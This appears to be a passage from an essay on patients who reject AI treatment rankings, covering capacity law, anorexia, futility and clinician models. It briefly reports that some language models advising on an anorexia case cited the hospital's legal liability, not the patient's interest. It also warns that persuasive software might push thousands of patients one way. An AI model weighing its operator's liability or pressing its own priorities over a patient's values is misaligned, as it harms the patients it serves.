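The man may wrongly believe that an operation makes cancer spread. He may have a heart condition that is missing from the software's data, or he may mind losing his sex life more than the ranking accounts for. His answer is the same in each case, so the urologist has to ask for his reasons. Lindblom and Gustavsson draw a similar distinction between preferences and reasons in *Computer programs for moral advice*, and argue that developers who want AI to give moral advice should train it on reasons.

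| Cause | How it shows | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has a fact wrong | His reason contains a false claim, or he can't describe the options accurately | Correct the mistake, ask again, and accept the new answer even if it is the same |
| The system has a fact wrong or lacks an option | The patient or clinician knows of an illness, a test result or a treatment that the system left out | Correct the input, run the ranking again and report the fault |
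| They weigh the outcomes differently | He accepts the likely results, and his choice moves to the top under his own weights | Use his weights |
| The patient holds a constraint | No improvement in the likely results would change his mind | Remove the options he rules out and rank the rest |
| The wish comes from illness or pressure | It is sudden, conflicts with what he has long said, or changes when a relative leaves the room | Talk to him alone, treat what can be treated, and assess his capacity if there is a specific reason to doubt it |
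| The ranking serves someone else | The order changes when the system leaves out cost or income | Show him the order without them, and tell him separately what the payer won't fund |

Checking the system's facts early makes sense because a small omission can reverse a close ranking. In the invented prostate calculation, surgery scored 0.934 and monitoring 0.927. If the man's heart condition gives him a 1 in 100 risk of dying in the operation, and death counts as 0, surgery's score falls to 0.99 × 0.934 = 0.925. Monitoring then ranks first, so he was right to refuse surgery even by the software's own standards.

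Pressure is harder to identify than a missing fact. A man who chooses monitoring because his wife needs him at home is considering her needs, as most husbands would. If he chooses it because she has told him he can't afford to be ill, somebody should talk to him alone. The software may also have influenced him, for instance through how it worded the options.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that software could help diagnose the disagreement. A program would take the patient's history, prognosis and goals, and produce a table showing where patient and doctor agree or differ and any factual errors either has made. This could save a lot of time in a dispute where each side has misunderstood the other. Nobody has tested it in such a dispute, though, and a family that has just heard terrible news may not want to see its disagreement with the doctors set out in a table.

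### Mental capacity

Sometimes a clinician has to consider whether the patient can make the decision at all. The law in England and Wales presumes that an adult can. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires a person to be able to:

1. understand the information that bears on the decision;
2. retain it;
3. use or weigh it in deciding;
4. communicate the decision.

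Someone who can't do one of these four things lacks capacity for that decision only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Courts consider the four abilities before the cause.

The test for capacity assesses how a person decides. If the 62-year-old can describe surgery and monitoring, remember both while he compares them, and say which he wants, he has capacity, whichever he chooses. A doctor who treated disagreement as a sign of incapacity would let patients decide only when they agreed with the doctor. Ranking software would make this problem worse, because a patient whose values differ from its defaults will often disagree with its rankings.

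A recent English case went further and asked whether patients must believe their doctors. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, by a barrister who took part in the appeal, quotes the judgment at length. Sudiksha Thirumalesh, who was 19, had a rare, incurable disease. Her organs were failing, but she was fully conscious. Her doctors wanted to move her to palliative care, which aims at comfort. She wanted a chance at experimental treatment in North America, and said she would rather "die trying to live".

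Two psychiatrists who assessed her thought she had capacity. In August 2023 a judge ruled that she didn't, on the grounds that she did not believe what her doctors told her and so could not use or weigh it. She died the next month. In 2024 the Court of Appeal set the ruling aside. The judges said that disbelief may be a sign that someone can't understand or weigh information, but doesn't establish this by itself. Inner Temple Library's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* (2025) includes a comment on a later case, and the comment describes the mistake as using disbelief as a "shortcut".

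The hospital's argument in that case concerned a prognosis on which the doctors agreed. A patient who rejects an AI system's ranking gives much less reason to doubt their capacity, because the ranking includes value judgements that nobody has to accept, and even its survival estimates may be wrong for this patient. The patient's distrust is sometimes a good reason to check the system's output.

### A woman with anorexia who refuses feeding

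The case of the young woman with anorexia and heart complications is much harder. She has not eaten any more during 24 hours in hospital than she did before, but her weight has been stable. Among clinicians, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing harm first. Fourteen language models also split, with some recommending tube-feeding, some recommending that her wishes be followed, and some recommending waiting and watching. A few responses cited legal liability, which is the hospital's concern rather than hers.

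Her doctors first need to find out whether she can make this decision, and neither split settles that. A person with anorexia may describe the danger to her heart accurately, yet be so afraid of gaining weight that the danger has no effect on her decision. She would understand the information but might be unable to use or weigh it.

Her firmness alone can't show this. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood may be just as unmoved by survival figures. It is more useful to ask how the refusal fits with everything else the person wants. The Witness can usually explain her refusal by a belief she has held for years and wants to live by. The woman with anorexia may say that she wants to live, go home and finish her degree, yet be unable to accept the one thing that would let her do so. This is evidence that her refusal comes from the illness. The evidence would be weaker if she had been ill for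 20 years, had been through many rounds of treatment, and said calmly that she did not want another.

Her doctors should also avoid treating her refusal of food as proof that the illness is in control and that she therefore lacks capacity. By that reasoning, nobody with anorexia could validly refuse to be fed, whatever they said.

A third option may be better than either side of the vote. Because her weight is stable, her doctors could monitor her heart, ask a psychiatrist to see her and talk to her again tomorrow. They would agree beforehand which changes in her heartbeat or blood tests would end the wait. Chandak and colleagues wrote their dilemmas to leave no obvious third option, but doctors on a ward have reason to look for one before anyone holds a patient down.

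If she lacks capacity, the doctors still need an analysis of her best interests before they can tube-feed her. The Court of Appeal held in 2026 that any treatment decision for an adult who lacks capacity requires this analysis, according to New Law Journal's *Court of Appeal rules on clinical decisions & mental capacity* (2026). For this woman, it would have to include the distress of forced feeding and the risk that she never trusts a hospital again. If she has capacity, the ordinary law of consent lets her refuse, although mental health law in some countries separately allows compulsory treatment.

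A ranking system can help here by alerting the team that nobody has recorded a capacity assessment and by estimating how the danger grows with each day of waiting. It should not list forced feeding among the ordinary options, because that would treat the patient's refusal as just another side effect that lowers an option's score.

### Refusing a treatment and demanding one

A patient with capacity can refuse any treatment, including one that would save her life. One American court said of this right that "its exercise requires no one's approval". Patients have no matching right to receive whatever treatment they ask for.

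A clinician can respect a refusal by not treating the patient, but meeting a demand, like the religious man's for a ventilator, may mean doing harm or using a bed that someone else needs. For example, the Court of Appeal's decision in Sudiksha Thirumalesh's case meant that she could refuse palliative care, but it did not oblige any hospital in America or Canada to treat her.

This asymmetry is easy to misuse. A man who prefers monitoring when the software ranks surgery first isn't demanding anything, since his urologist offers both. The developer should therefore separate which options the clinician is willing to provide from how those options rank. The patient may choose any option the clinician is willing to provide, even the one ranked last, and is making a demand only when asking for something else.

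Some wishes combine a refusal and a demand. A patient may want an operation but refuse the breathing tube that the surgeon considers essential. She can refuse the tube, but the surgeon can then decline to operate.

Writers disagree about how freely clinicians may refuse a patient's demand. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes some who think that only the patient can judge whether a treatment serves the patient's goals. They argue that a doctor's values shouldn't prevail just because they differ from the patient's. Others would limit patients to reasonable requests. They would exclude antibiotics for a viral infection, because they can't work, and treatments that will very probably do serious harm for a tiny chance of success.

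The second view seems right about both examples, but the first offers a useful warning that "I wouldn't want that if I were you" is not a medical reason. A clinician who declines a request should be able to point to the harm it would do, its lack of any effect, or the needs of other patients.

### When doctors call a treatment futile

Disputes over demands are most bitter when a doctor calls further treatment futile, a word with several meanings. In the quantitative sense, a treatment is futile if the chance or size of the benefit is too small. In the qualitative sense, it is futile if the quality of the life it would preserve is too poor, as with surgery on a blocked bowel for someone who will never regain consciousness.

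A better prediction model helps with only part of this. It might estimate a patient's chance of leaving hospital more accurately than the doctor, but if the estimate is 2%, the model can't determine whether that is too low to justify treatment. Patients can reasonably want a treatment with very poor odds when the alternative is certain death.

Predictions of futility can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose that 10 in 100 patients with a certain condition would survive with full treatment. Doctors think the condition is hopeless and stop treating 80 of the 100, who all die. If 2 of the other 20 survive, the hospital's records show 2 survivors in 100. A model trained on those records would estimate a 2% chance of survival. If the hospital stops treatment when the estimated chance is below 5%, it will now stop for everyone, and its next set of records will show no survivors.

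The paper's remedy is to give less weight to outcomes that an earlier decision influenced. In this example, a developer could count only the 20 patients who had full treatment, which gives the correct 10%. In a real hospital, these would probably be the patients who looked strongest, so the figure would be too high for the rest.

Doctors also sometimes tell a patient that treatment is futile when they are withholding it mainly because it costs too much. This is the most harmful confusion of the three, because a family that hears "nothing can be done" will not look for another hospital, appeal or raise the money. Limiting expensive care may be fair to other patients, but doctors should tell the patient that cost is the reason.

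Institutions often rely on a procedure because they can't agree on a definition. The American Medical Association recommends trying to resolve the dispute, then consulting an ethics committee, then transferring the patient to another institution, and only then stopping treatment. Texas lets doctors stop treatment they judge futile after consulting an ethics committee. In Canada, according to one paper, doctors can't make that decision alone, and an independent board or the person who decides for the patient has the final say. Critics say a committee of doctors just passes the decision from some doctors to others.

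The paper suggests that AI might supply an outside standard. A hospital would survey its community about when it is right to stop treatment, and a model would compare each dispute with the answers. If nearly everyone surveyed agreed with the doctors, the patient's request would look unreasonable. This might protect patients from a doctor with eccentric views. But it would also tend to count members of small religious groups as unreasonable because few people share their wishes, even though a rare wish isn't necessarily mistaken.

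AI can also add a third opinion to a two-sided dispute. If the doctor estimates a 1% chance of survival and the model estimates 6%, the family will naturally quote the model. The paper argues that the more accurate forecast should carry more weight in institutions where medical opinion decides, but that a forecast is something to discuss with the patient in institutions where the patient's goals decide. In either case, it insists that doctors or courts keep final responsibility for decisions about life and death.

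### A patient with pancreatic cancer who wants more treatment

*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 67-year-old whose pancreatic cancer has spread. Two kinds of drug treatment have failed, and the patient clearly wants aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis. An AI agent authorised to manage the patient's care calculates that a third kind would add very little survival and a lot of harm, partly because the patient is getting weaker, and it recommends palliative care. In another version, the agent gives the treatment, and the patient has severe side effects, declines quickly and dies.

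Bisson and colleagues conclude too quickly that the first version neglects autonomy and that the second fails to do good and avoid harm. A recommendation doesn't override a patient who remains free to reject it. The death in the second version doesn't prove that the treatment was wrong, because a decision has to be judged by what people knew when they made it. The bigger failure is that nobody in either version asks what the patient hopes the treatment will do.

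In an invented example, patients live for 3 months on average with palliative care alone, at a utility of 0.6, and for 3.5 months with the third treatment, at 0.45. Palliative care ranks first because it scores 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 quality-adjusted months, while the treatment scores 3.5 × 0.45 ≈ 1.6. But the patient may want above all to see a daughter's wedding in six months. If 10 in 100 patients live that long with palliative care and 15 in 100 with the treatment, the treatment is the better choice for that purpose. The ranking and the patient disagree here because they are using different outcome measures.

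The patient might instead believe that the treatment can cure the cancer. Then the oncologist has to say that it can't and ask again. Or the patient may fear that palliative care means being abandoned. In that case the list lacks an option, because doctors can give palliative care alongside drugs that attack the cancer.

If the patient understands all this and still wants the treatment, a trial with a time limit may satisfy both sides. The oncologist and patient agree in advance to stop if a scan after one or two rounds shows that the cancer has grown, or if the patient can no longer get out of bed. The oncologist may still decline if the patient is already so weak that the drugs would probably kill them sooner than the cancer would. The patient should hear this medical reason from a person, along with an offer of a second opinion.

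### Four ways for a clinician to respond

Clinicians respond to this kind of disagreement in different ways, partly because they have different ideas of their job. In 1992, Emanuel and Emanuel, in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship*, described four of these ideas and applied them to one patient. She was 43 and had breast cancer that had not reached her lymph nodes. She had recently divorced and had gone back to work as a legal aide to support herself. Surgeons could remove only the lump, and radiotherapy afterwards gave the same survival as removing the breast, about 80% after ten years. Whether to have chemotherapy as well was uncertain. (The medical details are now out of date.)

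| Model | The patient's values | The clinician's task | Advice on chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the clinician | Decide what is best, and present the information that encourages her to agree | Have it, because a few hard months are worth the possible extra years |
| Informative | Settled, and known to her | Give her all the facts and carry out her choice | The studies conflict, and she could join a trial if she wants |
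| Interpretive | Unclear to her, and partly in conflict | Help her work out what she wants and which option fits | Leave it out, because months of treatment don't fit what she has said about her life |
| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Argue for the health-related values that seem most worthwhile, without coercing her | Join a trial, which offers excellent care and will help other women |

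Suppose a system that scores only survival ranks surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy together first, and the same plan without chemotherapy second, but the patient prefers the second. If chemotherapy raised ten-year survival from 80 to 83 women in 100 (an invented figure), it would make no difference to whether the other 97 lived that long. She knows this and doesn't think a 3 in 100 chance of benefit is worth months of treatment while she rebuilds her life. Nobody has made a mistake, and the system should weigh survival against the burden of treatment as she does, which will rank her choice first.

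Her clinician should respond differently if she also wants to skip radiotherapy. At the time, 30 to 40% of women who skipped it had a recurrence in the breast. If her reason is that she can't leave work every day, early morning appointments or a letter to her employer might suit her much better than a higher risk of recurrence.

The models are more useful as responses to different causes of disagreement than as rivals. A patient who has a fact wrong needs an informative clinician, while one who changes her mind every day needs an interpretive one. A ranking with one set of values for everybody resembles the paternalistic model, because it assumes everyone shares the same standard for what is best. An unranked list resembles the informative model, which works badly for people who don't yet know what they want.

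### How hard to persuade

Persuasion is part of the deliberative model. Emanuel and Emanuel compare its clinician to a friend or teacher, who tells the patient what she should do as well as what she could do. The case for persuasion is that discussion can improve people's values, and that a clinician who sees a patient about to make a bad choice and says nothing shows her little respect. Many frightened patients also want to know what their doctor thinks.

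The argument against this is that the doctor and patient aren't equals. The patient is ill and looking for security, while the doctor has the knowledge and controls the treatment. The doctor's suggestion can feel to the patient like a condition of good care. The doctor may also be wrong about which values are worthwhile, and the patient has to live with the result.

The deliberative clinician in the example keeps to limits that other clinicians could adopt. She discusses only values related to the illness, leaves the decision to the patient, and mentions that she has no part in the trial she recommends. Within those limits, the 62-year-old's urologist can warn him that his cancer may spread while he looks after his wife, and ask whether somebody else could help. The urologist would not discuss whether a husband ought to put his wife first, because that question is not about the illness.

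Software has less justification than a clinician for trying to persuade a patient. The deliberative model depends on a clinician who knows the patient and wants what is best for her. A program may have only the patient's record, and its owner may profit from one of the options. It can also make the same argument to thousands of patients, so a single mistaken priority would push all of them in the same direction.

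A reasonable rule is to correct factual mistakes as often as necessary, but to argue about values once. The software can show the best reason against the patient's choice and not repeat it. A clinician might return to the subject if the choice is irreversible or if something changes, such as a new scan. Asking every day until the patient gives in is pressure, even if each conversation is polite.

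### Overrides, records and liability

Bisson and colleagues propose that a practitioner, a patient or a proxy (someone who decides for the patient) should be able to question and reject an AI agent's decision. They also want a human to step in automatically when a treatment is high-risk or irreversible. These people need different powers:

- A patient with capacity can reject any option, and choose any option that the clinician is willing to provide.
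- A clinician can correct the ranking and decline to give a treatment, but can't impose one on a patient who has capacity.
- A proxy can decide only when the patient can't, and should go by what the patient would have wanted. A son can't override his competent father.
- A payer can refuse to fund an option, but should have no power to change its place in the ranking.

A right to reject the advice is not much use to patients who don't feel able to use it. *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care* (Arbelaez Ossa, Rost and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 patients in Basel and 21 professionals who work on medical AI. Patients often thought AI was too complex for them to play a real part, so some relied on their doctors and others saw AI as something to accept or reject. The paper also cites British research in which patients wanted to be able to contest an AI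 system's decisions, but most expected doctors to have the final say over the care plan. Clinicians should therefore invite disagreement, for example by asking "What would make this the wrong choice for you?"

When patient and ranking disagree, a useful record would contain:

- the ranking, the version of the system and the information it used;
- what the patient wanted, in the patient's own words, and why;
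- the cause of the disagreement, and any correction to the facts;
- any doubt about capacity, with the evidence for it;
- who made the final decision, and what would be a reason to reconsider it.

Bisson and colleagues want the system to record who overrides it, so that someone is accountable. This is sensible for clinicians, but the word "override" makes a patient's ordinary choice sound like breaking the rules. If a woman picks the second option because it suits her life, the system should record that she chose it and why. A hospital can then count the reasons across many patients. If 30 out of 100 people reject the top option because it requires daily travel, the developer should probably add travel to the ranking.

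The law on AI advice is unsettled, but ordinary medical law gives some guidance. In a negligence claim, a court generally considers whether the doctor took reasonable care. It would probably treat the software's recommendation as evidence about that, rather than as the standard the doctor had to meet. A doctor who departs from the ranking because an informed patient wants something else, and writes down the conversation, should be in a fairly strong position.

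Following the ranking also carries legal risks. A doctor who tells the patient only about the top option may breach the duty to warn and inform that the UK Supreme Court set out in the Montgomery case, however accurate the software is. It is unlawful to treat a patient who has capacity and refuses, even if the system gave the treatment a perfect score.

Doctors may still feel safer with the top option, because they can cite the ranking if something goes wrong. A hospital can reduce their fear of blame with a written policy stating that following an informed patient's choice among the available options is consistent with good care. Without such a policy, doctors will be tempted to persuade patients to accept the top option in order to protect themselves legally.

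A patient's choice also shouldn't relieve everyone else of responsibility. If the software wrongly estimated that chemotherapy would save 3 women in 100 instead of 15, the woman did not accept the risk she actually ran. The developer, the hospital and the doctor would each be responsible for their part in the error. Assigning responsibility gets harder as people hand more of the decision to software. In early 2025, members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would recognise AI systems as practitioners able to prescribe drugs. If such a system prescribed alone, a doctor might not have reviewed the figures, and lawmakers would have to decide in advance who is responsible for them.
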